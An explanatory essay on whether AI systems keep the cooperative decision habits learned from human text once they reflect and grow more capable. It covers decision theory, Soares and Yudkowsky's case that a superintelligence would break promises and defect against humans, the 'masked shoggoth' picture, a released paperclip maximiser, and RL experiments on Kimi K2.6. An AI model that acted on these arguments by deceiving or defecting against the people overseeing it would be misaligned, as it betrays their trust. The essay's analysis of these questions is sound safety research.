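# Whether reflection and rising capability remove the decision patterns AI systems learn from humans

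## The question and the ideas it needs

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of human writing. They pick up facts and grammar, but also human ways of deciding, including habits of cooperation such as returning a favour or trusting a stranger who has just as much to lose. An *inherited pattern* is a way of deciding that an AI system has because it learned from human data. It is an open question whether such patterns last in a system capable of serious *reflection*, which means examining and revising its own habits, methods of reasoning and goals.

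According to one argument, a superintelligence (a system far better than people at nearly all reasoning) would see the habits it learned from humans as accidents of training and drop them. It would act instead on a *derived policy*, a rule it worked out from its own goals and beliefs. The habits would have *washed out*, meaning they no longer influenced what the system did, and its choices would no longer correlate with human choices.

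The opposing argument starts from *convergence*, the tendency of different reasoners to reach the same conclusion because it is correct or because it works. Two agents who find the right answer will choose alike even if they learned from different sources. This is close to Douglas Hofstadter's *superrationality*, the idea that rational players in a symmetric game should expect to choose alike and therefore cooperate.

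Both arguments are about how strongly one agent's choice is correlated with another's, and whether that correlation gives either of them a reason to cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma is the usual example for studying this.

### The game, and how much correlation it takes

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*). Two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. In the version below, cooperating amounts to giving up 1 so that the other player gets 2. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

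| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, the agent gets 1 more by defecting. The same holds for the other player, so two players who follow this reasoning get 0 each when they could have had 1 each. The game is *one-shot*, meaning they play it once and neither can reward or punish the other in a later round.

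The payoffs have to include everything a player cares about, which people find hard to imagine. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises the prison story for asking readers to pretend they feel nothing for their partner. It replaces the partner with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that cares only about how many paperclips exist. Humanity and the maximiser compete for a substance that can either cure a fatal disease or make paperclips. Mutual cooperation saves 2 billion people and mutual defection saves 1 billion. If only the humans defect, they save 3 billion, and if only the maximiser defects, they save nobody. This is the table above with 1 added to every human payoff. Few readers will feel that fairness obliges them to give up a billion lives for two paperclips.

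Now suppose that the two choices are linked in some way. Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and *q* the probability that the other cooperates if the agent defects. Cooperating brings 1 with probability *p* and −1 with probability 1 − *p*, which comes to 2*p* − 1. Defecting brings 2 with probability *q* and otherwise 0, which comes to 2*q*. An agent who goes by these expected payoffs cooperates when 2*p* − 1 is greater than 2*q*, and that simplifies to

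*p* − *q* > 1/2.

The difference *p* − *q* is the *correlation gap*. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two agents whose decisions are 80% correlated, so if one cooperates, the other does too with probability 0.8. If they match on defection at the same rate, *q* is 0.2 and the gap is 0.6. Cooperating is then worth 0.6 and defecting 0.4. If the correlation drops to 70%, cooperating is worth 0.4 and defecting 0.6.

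A high chance that the other player will cooperate is not enough to make cooperating the better choice. Suppose the other player cooperates 95% of the time regardless of what the agent does. Then *p* and *q* are both 0.95, the gap is zero, and defecting is worth 1.9 against 0.9 for cooperating. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* gives a simpler example, a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. An agent that only wants a high payoff defects against the rock. The essay makes an exception if the agent expects to meet mostly opponents who cooperate only with agents that cooperate with rocks, because cooperating with the rock would then raise its payoff.

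For other stakes, if cooperating costs the agent *c* and gives the other player *b*, cooperation is worth *pb* − *c* and defection is worth *qb*. Cooperation is therefore better when the gap, *p* − *q*, exceeds *c*/*b*. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a game in which each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating in this game costs $1,000 and gives the other player $1,000,000, so any gap above 0.001 is enough.

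The same threshold applies to Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave a visible $1,000 behind. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, the gap is 2*a* − 1. The gap exceeds 0.001 when *a* exceeds 50.05%, and *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* recommends leaving the $1,000 above that accuracy.

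The ratio *c*/*b* works only if cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by the same amount whatever the other player does. Otherwise *p* and *q* matter separately, and the agent has to use the full expected-payoff formulas that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives. Suppose a lone cooperator loses 5 instead of 1. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, cooperating is worth −0.2 and defecting is worth 0.4, so defecting is better. If *p* is 1 and *q* is 0.4, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 0.8, so cooperating is better, even though *p* − *q* is 0.6 in both cases.

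An AI system's choice depends on its own probability estimates. A person might put the gap at 0.7 because a chatbot converses like a human. If the AI system has a better model of both parties and puts the gap at 0.1, it defects, regardless of the person's estimate. The person could also err in the other direction, by missing a connection that the AI system detects.

*Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* describes a case where the gap is zero from the AI's side. Someone holds a paperclip maximiser in a box, can't really read its workings, and releases it on a hunch that there is a 50% chance it will share the universe. They would have had the same hunch about a treacherous maximiser, so the maximiser gains nothing by being honest.

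### Three readings of "if"

The definitions of *p* and *q* both contain the word "if", and decision theorists disagree about what it should mean. The disagreement is sharpest when an agent plays against a copy of itself. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of this case, an agent and her psychological twin know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, but they choose in separate rooms and cannot communicate. We can use the payoffs in the table above.

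Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. Her choice cannot affect her twin in the other room, so the probability *r* that the twin cooperates is the same whichever act she considers. Cooperating is worth 2*r* − 1 and defecting is worth 2*r*, so defecting is better by 1 for every value of *r*. Both twins therefore defect and get nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* entry calls cooperation here "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does not cause one. Critics answer that agents who ignore such signs end up poorer. In the parallel dispute over Newcomb's problem, defenders of CDT reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. They can accept that it would be wise to cultivate the rewarded disposition beforehand and still hold that the act itself is irrational.

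Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. Here *p* and *q* are ordinary conditional probabilities. Learning that she had cooperated would make her nearly certain that her twin had too, and the same goes for defecting, so *p* is close to 1 and *q* is close to 0. Cooperation is worth about 1 and defection about 0, so she cooperates. EDT counts correlation from any source, and this is the standard complaint against it. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A simple evidential reasoner gives up smoking to avoid the bad news, even though quitting doesn't reduce the risk of cancer. Some versions of EDT avoid this result. One uses Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", which holds that an agent who has already noticed her urge to smoke learns nothing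 more about the lesion from smoking.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), she chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision function everywhere it is computed. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises this as choosing how you would like all instances of your decision function to behave. Her twin runs the same function, so she compares a world where it returns "cooperate" in both rooms with one where it returns "defect" in both, and she cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The designs may differ, but if both work, both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. They call this link *subjunctive dependence* and distinguish it from coincidence. If both calculators also happen to be pink, painting one green leaves the other pink. An FDT agent therefore smokes in the lesion case, because whether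 she gets cancer doesn't depend on the output of her decision function.

If a function returns "cooperate" on some input, it does so by logical necessity, yet an FDT agent has to reason about what would follow if it returned something else. Yudkowsky and Soares, who invented FDT, call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning its main drawback relative to CDT. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* likewise concludes that FDT needs something like a formal theory of logical causality. This gap hardly matters with an exact twin, but it matters a great deal with a partner who is only somewhat similar, because someone has to specify how much of the partner's behaviour depends on the shared function. The 80% example assumes a number for this. FDT belongs to a wider family called "logical decision theory". Agents in this family have no general tendency to favour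 one another, and an FDT agent defects against a CDT agent.

How much an inherited pattern matters to a decision depends on the decision theory. Suppose a person and an AI system both tend to cooperate because the AI system absorbed the tendency from human text. Their choices are correlated, and an evidential reasoner can include that correlation in *p* and *q*, at least until it notices its own tendency and its act gives it no further evidence about the other player. A functional reasoner needs more than a shared origin. It has to ask whether the two are working out the same thing when they decide, like the calculators doing a sum, or are alike only superficially, like calculators with the same colour of casing. A causal reasoner with no contact with the other player sets the gap between *p* and *q* to zero in either case.

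### How a model gets human patterns, and the levels at which they can sit

A language model is first trained to predict how documents such as books, news articles, computer code and web forum arguments continue. This stage is called *pretraining*. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting such text well requires modeling the people in it. Their example is a short story about a man whose former colleague wants him to recommend her for a job he has been quietly pursuing himself. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what both of them want and what a person in his position might do. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or *personas*, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. That later training includes *reinforcement learning*, which makes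 responses more likely when they score well and less likely when they score badly.

Some of the evidence Marks and colleagues give is persuasive because it is odd. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why a developer would have trained for that. Research on the models' internals also supports their account, since the representations active when a model reads about a sarcastic or secretive human also drive those traits in the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is and leave open that something besides the Assistant persona may steer what a model does.

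A decision pattern that a model learned from people could be any of at least three kinds of thing.

The simplest pattern is a habit of action, a direct link from a type of situation to a type of act. A model with a habit of cooperating does so when a prompt looks like the many stories and game theory exercises in which the decent character cooperates. The model need not calculate anything to do this, and it may not cooperate if the same game is presented as a dispute over warehouse prices.

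An inherited pattern can also be a method of reasoning, a way of getting from a situation to a choice. People often decide by asking what would happen if everyone in their position did the same, or what the other side is probably thinking. A model that has learned to reason this way will cooperate in some games and defect in others, depending on the answers to those questions.

Finally, a system may value something for itself, such as fairness or the other player's welfare. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* traces these feelings in people to ancestors who repeatedly faced the same dilemmas with the same partners. People now have them even when they play a game only once with a stranger. Such values change the payoffs. If an agent counts each unit of the other player's payoff as a quarter of a unit of its own, the gap it needs in the table above falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. If it counts the other's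 payoff at more than half its own, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, so the choice no longer depends on correlation.

Testing an agent against an opponent whose move is already fixed, so that the gap is zero, helps to tell the three apart. An agent acting from habit still cooperates as long as the wording is familiar. An agent that bases its choice on links between the two players' choices defects, because there are none. An agent that cares enough about the other player still cooperates, but it has no reason to if the opponent is an object that can't benefit, such as a rock.

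In ordinary use, all three can look the same. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post about predicting an AI system's motives from the behaviour that training favours, warns that systems that behave almost identically in training can later produce radically different outcomes, depending on their motives. The post also concedes that the behavioral selection model leaves out the effect of reflection on those motives. Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning instils. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* contrasts the prediction that powerful systems will pursue reward for its own sake with the view that reward trains context-dependent patterns of thought into them.

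Two agents can behave the same way for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that real twins cooperate with each other in prisoner's dilemmas more often than strangers do, but nothing suggests that they use the argument about copies to decide. An AI system can likewise copy what humans do without using the same decision procedure, much as a child can memorise that 6288 + 1048 is 7336 without being able to add.

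## The argument that a reflective superintelligence would discard human heuristics

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented functional decision theory (FDT), believe that rational agents can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but they expect a superintelligence to defect against humans, whatever habits it picked up from human text. Soares made the decision-theoretic part of the case in 2022, and he and Yudkowsky filled in much of the rest in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument can be laid out in six steps.

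1. Human honour and fairness are shortcuts. They evolved because our ancestors dealt with the same people again and again, and an agent can get the same benefits by other means.
2. Training on human text and human approval copies at best the outward form of these dispositions.
3. A capable agent that examines itself notices where a habit costs it something it wants.
4. It stops following the habit and acts on a policy derived from its goals.
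5. Under that policy it cooperates only where the other party's choice depends on its own.
6. Human choices don't depend on a superintelligence's choice in that way, so it doesn't cooperate with humans.

The last step of the argument assumes that people cannot read an AI system's mind well enough to make their own choice depend on what it will do. The rest of the argument is about the system itself.

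### Honour as a shortcut

People sometimes keep a promise after the other side has done its part and can offer them nothing more. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky give the standard explanation. A reputation for honesty is valuable, but its benefits lie far in the future, which makes it hard for natural selection to produce people who are honest only when their reputation is at stake. An instinctive dislike of lying and cheating was easier to evolve. People also act on this instinct when it doesn't benefit them, and some have even chosen death over dishonour.

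An instinct against cheating can stand in for a calculation about how long a relationship will last. Suppose two players repeat a game in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other gains 2, with probability *d* of another round after each one. The agent's partner plays Tit for Tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the agent's previous move. Always cooperating brings the agent 1 per round, for an average total of 1/(1 − *d*). Always defecting brings 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so cooperating is better when *d* is greater than 1/2. An agent that can estimate *d* doesn't need a sense of honour here. It cooperates when the relationship is likely to last and defects when it isn't, whereas someone with a fixed dislike of cheating cooperates either way and forgoes 1 in the final round.

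Among real people, honour weakens when power becomes unequal, but it doesn't reliably disappear. Soares and Yudkowsky note that nearly all known cultures have promises, but not all of them expect people to keep deals with strangers. European colonists broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. In terms of the game, those colonists believed they were playing the last round. In the same chapter, Soares and Yudkowsky also mention European factions that mostly kept their deals and rulers who generously rewarded foreign supporters.

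The claim that other means could serve the same purpose rests on a comparison with curiosity, which another part of the supplement, *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, sets out at length. Curiosity makes people look into odd noises and discoloured patches of ground, and sometimes they find something useful. An agent can get the same benefit by estimating directly whether information is worth the effort of collecting it. It can even learn from past cases that oddities sometimes prove useful for reasons nobody foresaw, and investigate them as a matter of policy without enjoying it. Similarly, a chess player can protect pawns without being fond of them. Soares and Yudkowsky think the same holds for honour and friendship. Soares's essay *Niceness is unnatural* gives several substitutes for kindness, including a record of honesty, a mind that others can read, and merging outright with potential allies.

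This is a good argument for a limited conclusion, that an agent that never had a sense of honour could manage without one. It does not show that an agent that has one would give it up, since a person can accept the evolutionary explanation of their own honesty and stay honest.

### What training copies

Developers train language models by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small changes to a model's internal numbers so that its output scores better. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that gradient descent will produce the same shortcut as evolution did. Soares says human kindness could vary in many ways, such as how far people adopt another person's goals, how long their patience lasts, and which kinds of cheating they watch for. A mind built differently would probably differ in these respects. Even if training on examples of kept deals gave a system a lasting preference, he and Yudkowsky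 expect that preference to resemble promise-keeping about as much as eating ice cream resembles having descendants. Ice cream satisfies tastes that evolved because they once helped people reproduce, but eating it doesn't help them do so.

They accept that weaker systems may keep their word. A developer can use gradient descent to make a model talk like an honourable human, and this "mask" may have a good deal of control over what the model does. They expect the mask, like many other patches, to fail "under superintelligent load", and they regard the later system as a different person who need not keep the earlier one's promises.

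The word "mask" suggests that something else is wearing it. Marks and colleagues describe two pictures of how a language model relates to its Assistant persona. In one, the model is a "masked shoggoth", named after a monster from horror fiction, which plays the Assistant to further its own aims. In the other, the model is more like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, and has no aims that the Assistant could be serving. A more capable shoggoth might well drop the act. In the operating-system picture, there is no separate agent to drop the act, and greater capability might just produce a cleverer Assistant. Whether the human patterns survive would then depend on what the Assistant itself does when it reflects. Marks and colleagues leave open which picture is more accurate.

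Some of their evidence suggests that training does more than copy outward behaviour. In one experiment they report, researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German. The training had included no demonstrations of Pangolin doing this, so the model must have drawn on the description of the character and acted accordingly.

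Current language models also reuse their representations of human characters for the Assistant. This matters for Soares's argument that AI systems are unlikely to develop empathy. He suggests that humans understand other people with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, so the thought of someone else's pain can easily hurt. He argues that an AI system is much less likely to represent humans and itself in overlapping formats. The reuse in current models is roughly this kind of overlap, so it removes one reason for thinking that empathy could not arise. It isn't itself empathy, since sharing a representation of sarcasm is very different from minding that somebody is hurt.

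The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes the comparison with evolution in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025). He notes that natural selection could not have aimed human motives at genetic fitness, because until recently no human had the concept. A language model, by contrast, acquires the concept of honesty early in its training. He grants that a system can understand honesty without caring about it, but argues that having the concept so early makes honesty more likely to end up among its motives. He also argues that anyone who counts a model's bad behaviour in an unfamiliar situation as a sign that alignment is hard should count good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a sign that it is easier.

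Carlsmith agrees with Soares and Yudkowsky on some points. He thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look strange to us if we understood them, and that this strangeness will persist or grow in more powerful ones. He also accepts that a system with slightly wrong long-term goals, pursuing them as hard as possible, would leave a world of almost no value to humans. But he hopes for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks such systems can be fairly alien and still be safe.

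The claim that training on human text gives a model only the outward form of human behaviour is therefore a prediction about training, and it looks too strong for current models. Anthropic's summary of the *persona selection model* describes human-like behaviour as the default and adds that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. Soares and Yudkowsky concede in their discussion of curiosity that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. But evidence from today's assistants can't settle what a superintelligence would be like, particularly if much more of its training rewards success at difficult tasks.

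### What reflection removes

Even a deeply ingrained pattern might not last once a system starts to revise itself. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, also from the supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky compare two flaws that a human might see in an AI system. A system that keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments will want to correct this, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. Another system wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When it reflects, it sees that having this goal leads to more giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants, so it keeps the goal. They call such goals "self-endorsing".

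The argument applies to curiosity as well as to faulty predictions, unless the system happens to be fond of its curiosity. A system that has an impulse to investigate things, but no attachment to that impulse, may conclude that it has outgrown it. The system can then remove the impulse and deliberate about what is worth finding out.

The same argument applies to a habit of cooperating. Suppose an agent cares only about its own payoff, and its habit leads it to cooperate in 1,000 one-shot games where the opponents' moves are already fixed and defecting would earn it more. The agent gives up a higher payoff in every game. It might still keep the habit if working out each case took too much effort, or if onlookers would trust it less after a defection. The first reason weakens as reasoning takes less effort, so the argument for discarding the habit grows stronger as systems become more capable.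 The agent can work out the second reason for itself, so if it cooperated for that reason, it would already be following a policy it had derived.

Reflection would probably lead an agent to narrow an inherited method of reasoning rather than discard it. For example, an agent might learn from people to ask what would happen if everyone in its position made the same choice. Against an exact copy of itself, this question leads it to cooperate, and it gets 1 instead of 0. Against a rock marked "cooperate", the question also leads it to cooperate, but there it gives up 1 for nothing. An agent that noticed this difference would have reason to use the method only with partners who really do choose as it does.

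The argument is weakest when the system values the other player's welfare as an end in itself. If it gives the other's payoff more than half the weight of its own, it gains by cooperating whether or not the two players' choices are linked, so reflection gives it no reason to stop. If it gives the other's payoff only a tenth of the weight of its own, cooperating leaves it 0.8 worse off, and it defects unless the choices are linked. Even if it defects, it has no reason to delete its small concern for the other player, because it would expect the deletion to make things worse by its present standards.

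Soares and Yudkowsky imagine an agent that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes and is considering whether to change itself into one that pursues happiness. It correctly predicts that it would be glad of the change afterwards, but it declines because there would be fewer cubes. Soares and Yudkowsky use the example to argue that AI systems won't adopt human values that they lack. By the same reasoning, a system that already valued fairness for its own sake would refuse a change that removed that value.

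In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares answers that real training leaves behind half-formed, conflicting values. He imagines an AI system that is kind when it thinks about particular people, but whose abstract reasoning about game theory supports unkind policies. On reflection, it decides that the game theory is right, removes its kindness and installs other tools to do the same work. In another scenario, the system notices that its niceness responds only to a smiling human in front of its camera. It could resolve this inconsistency by extending the niceness to people it can't see, but it discards the niceness instead.

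Soares calls these specific examples implausible but uses them to argue that small differences in how a mind settles its inner conflicts can lead to very different final values. This is a persuasive reason to expect unpredictability, but a weaker reason to expect inherited kindness to disappear, because a mind could also settle the conflict in favor of kindness. In Soares's human example, a person enjoys sneering at outsiders but has a faint doubt about it, and reflection strengthens the doubt until they stop. He and Yudkowsky also mention people who at first saw slavery as no concern of theirs but came to think it mattered. Soares writes that desirable properties "likely get shredded under reflection", but the examples are not enough to show that this is likely.

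### When the derived policy calls for cooperation

Soares kept meeting people who knew some decision theory and hoped that a paperclip maximiser using logical decision theory might leave humanity a few stars, since such agents cooperate with one another in one-shot dilemmas. In 2022 he replied that these agents cooperate to get more of what they want.

He made the point with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which an entity called Omicron puts $1,000,000 in the closed box regardless of what the agent will do. An agent that would leave the visible $1,000 in the original problem takes both boxes here, just as it defects against the rock marked "cooperate".

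In his example of a world where it is better to cooperate with the rock, 10% of opponents are such rocks. The other 90% are watchers, who cooperate only with an agent that cooperates with them and would also cooperate with a rock. With the payoffs used so far, an agent that cooperates with everyone averages 1 per game. An agent that defects against rocks gets 2 from each rock and nothing from the watchers, which averages 0.2. Cooperating with rocks is the better policy as long as watchers make up more than half of the opponents.

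Soares thinks that the real universe is nothing like this, and that counting opponents would be misleading anyway, because the agent cares about how much each one has to offer. If the stakes with a rock are a hundred times as large as with a watcher, sparing the rocks is worthwhile only if watchers make up more than 99% of opponents. On his account, humans who release an AI system without being able to tell whether it will reciprocate are rocks holding an enormous prize. He doubts that many distant civilisations would punish a system for taking it, or that they could offer enough to make up for half of the reachable universe.

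A single star system is roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. If release is worth all of those resources to an AI system, then by the correlation gap formula, promising one star system in exchange is worthwhile whenever keeping the promise raises the probability of release by more than 10⁻²⁴. That seems a very low bar. Soares answers that a superintelligence could study the humans involved and become certain, to within less than 10⁻²⁴, that their decision did not depend on what it would later do. This would take about as much evidence as 80 fair coin tosses all landing heads. That a superintelligence could learn this much is Soares's guess and doesn't follow from the decision theory.

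The policy has some mathematical backing. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, studied programs that can read each other's source code before they play. Soares and Yudkowsky's chapter on promises describes FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because the proof is easy, so it misses the gain from defecting. PrudentBot defects against certain "suckers" like this while still cooperating with other programs that provably cooperate with it.

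These results show that selfish agents can cooperate in one-shot games when each can verify the other's reasoning. The word "only" makes the fifth step a stronger claim, which holds under two conditions. The first is that the agent uses logical decision theory, since an EDT agent might cooperate with a human because of a correlation that neither of them controls. The second is that the agent doesn't care enough about what happens to the other player to cooperate for that reason. If training has instilled enough concern for people, the agent's derived policy will include cooperation with humans who can offer it nothing. The decision-theoretic part of the argument therefore depends on the earlier prediction that training won't instill lasting concern of this kind.

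Some critics agree that decision theory gives humans no claim to a large share of the universe, but they still expect AI systems to spend perhaps a millionth or a trillionth of their resources on what living humans want. They note that people show at least that much concern for weaker creatures, and that AI developers reward their systems for treating people well.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Soares and Yudkowsky reply that caring a little is not enough unless the system cares in the right way. Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" could lead an AI system to grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. The system could also keep humanity's values fixed as they were in the 2020s, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Soares and Yudkowsky grant the preference only for the sake of argument, because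 they mostly expect reflection to remove it as well. That expectation depends on Soares's picture of values that are half-formed and in conflict, since on their own account a system with a settled preference would endorse keeping it.

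## How training keeps or overwrites human patterns

Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI system loses its human habits by examining them and finding that they interfere with its goals. Reinforcement learning can remove the same habits from a system that never examines them. If defecting earns more reward than cooperating, training weakens a habit of cooperating. How much of the habit remains depends on what the training rewards and how strongly it keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

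### Reward and the old policy

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible response. To raise a model's reward without letting it drift too far from what it learned in pretraining, developers commonly look for the policy with the highest average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the new policy and the old one. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the responses that the new policy gives. It is zero if the policies are the same and grows as they move apart.

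If π₀(*y*) is the old probability of a response *y*, and *r*(*y*) is its reward, the best policy is

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The case of two actions is easy to check. Suppose the model used to cooperate with probability *x*₀ and now does so with probability *x*. Raising *x* a little changes the average reward at the rate *r*(cooperate) − *r*(defect). It changes the penalty at the rate β × (ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)] − ln[*x*₀/(1 − *x*₀)]). At the best *x* these rates are equal, which means that the new odds of cooperating are the old odds multiplied by exp([*r*(cooperate) − *r*(defect)]/β).

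*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves the general version and describes the outcome as the old policy tilted by the reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same formula applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a check that an answer is correct.

Suppose a model has learned from human text to cooperate 90% of the time, so its odds of cooperating are 9 to 1. As in the prisoner's dilemma used so far, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

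| β | Odds multiplied by | Cooperation after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 77% |
| 0.25 | 0.018 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.04% |

Training preserves most of the human pattern when the penalty is strong and almost none of it when the penalty is weak. The result also depends on the model's initial behavior. A model that began by cooperating 99.99% of the time would still cooperate 31% of the time at β = 0.1.

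The formula preserves the relative frequencies of human behaviors that earn equal rewards. Suppose people who cooperate split a prize twice as often as they take turns. If both earn the same reward, the trained model keeps that ratio, even if it now defects most of the time. A reward for winning at negotiation could therefore remove a model's generosity but leave its human turns of phrase unchanged.

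The formula also cannot introduce an action that the old policy never takes, since zero multiplied by any number is zero. In practice, a model also has to try an action before a reward can make it more common.

### Whether the starting point washes out

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as Bayesian updating. The old policy serves as the *prior*, the probabilities a reasoner holds before seeing the evidence, and exp(*r*/β) as the evidence. Enough shared evidence normally makes a prior almost irrelevant, which suggests that enough training would make a human pattern almost irrelevant too.

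For example, two people know that a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time. One is 90% sure that it favours heads, and the other is only 10% sure. They watch 20 tosses, and 14 land heads. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same number. The first person is now 99.99% sure and the second 99.0% sure, so the gap between them has shrunk from 80 percentage points to about one.

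David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. If two reasoners see the same growing sequence of observations and update by Bayes' rule, they will almost surely end up giving nearly the same probabilities to everything that could happen later in the sequence. The theorem requires that neither start by ruling out anything the other considers possible. It covers only predictions of further observations, so the two can still disagree about things that make no difference to what they will see.

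Each toss of the coin adds evidence, whereas more penalised training at the same β only brings the model closer to the same best policy. With β = 1, a model that starts at 90% cooperation ends at 77%, and one that starts at 50% ends at 27%, however long the training lasts. The difference nearly disappears if the developer lowers β to 0.1, since both models then cooperate less than 0.05% of the time. It also nearly disappears if the developer starts enough new rounds of training, each from the last trained model, because four rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at 0.25.

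Coin tosses give evidence about which coin is being tossed, but rewards aren't evidence in this ordinary sense because they show only what the scorer favours. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* therefore calls the reward term a "pseudo-likelihood". Two models trained on the same rewards may come to agree because those rewards favour correct answers, or because they favour a mistake.

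It is hard to think of observations that could settle the choice between decision theories the way the tosses settle which coin it is. *Timeless Decision Theory* notes that in Newcomb's problem, supporters of causal and evidential decision theory both expect the evidential theorists to end up with the money. Seeing this happen would leave the odds between the theories unchanged, because both sides considered it equally likely. They disagree about which probabilities to use when making a decision, which a record of who got rich can't settle.

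Observation can settle narrower questions, such as which agents earn the most in a given environment, but someone has to decide what to compare. In a twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent earns more by defecting if its twin's choice is held fixed, but pairs that both cooperate earn more than pairs that both defect. Developers choose between these comparisons, intentionally or not, when they decide how to score a model's answers.

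### The Kimi K2.6 experiment

In August 2026, researchers tested what such scoring does to the views about decision theory of Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes the experiment. The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model reading the same prompt. In one, two stallholders at a one-day fair choose whether to keep the standard price or slash it. Others involve a shared garden plot or fishing boats on a small lake, and one only asks for a haiku, which is scored on whether it mentions a river. Many prompts had the payoffs used so far, and in others a lone defector earned 10 instead of 2. The researchers avoided words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

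At each training step, Kimi wrote 16 answers to each prompt. An answer's grade was the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15 answers. Training made answers graded above the group's average more likely and those graded below it less likely. The researchers continued until the model settled, which took 70 steps, or about 36,000 answers.

A sample answer to the fairground prompt from the start of training is long and goes back and forth. It notes that slashing the price is better whatever the other vendor does, then reasons that two identical models will choose alike, mentions Hofstadter's superrationality, and decides to hold the price. The sample from step 70 is much shorter. It also mentions that the other vendor is the same model, but argues that neither choice can influence the other because they are made simultaneously, and decides to slash the price.

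Kimi also moved toward CDT outside the games. When the researchers asked which decision theory is correct, in 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT as before training. On 24 of the 130 attitude questions in a decision theory benchmark, its answer moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and on 2 it moved the other way. The net shift was about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. Only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, and 3 were abstract.

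Kimi's new view depended on the wording of the question. Before training, Kimi never answered yes when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, and afterwards it did so 18 times out of 20. The researchers also asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum whose users mostly favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma. Kimi answered no every time, both before and after training, and mentioning the forum was enough to bring back the argument for cooperating.

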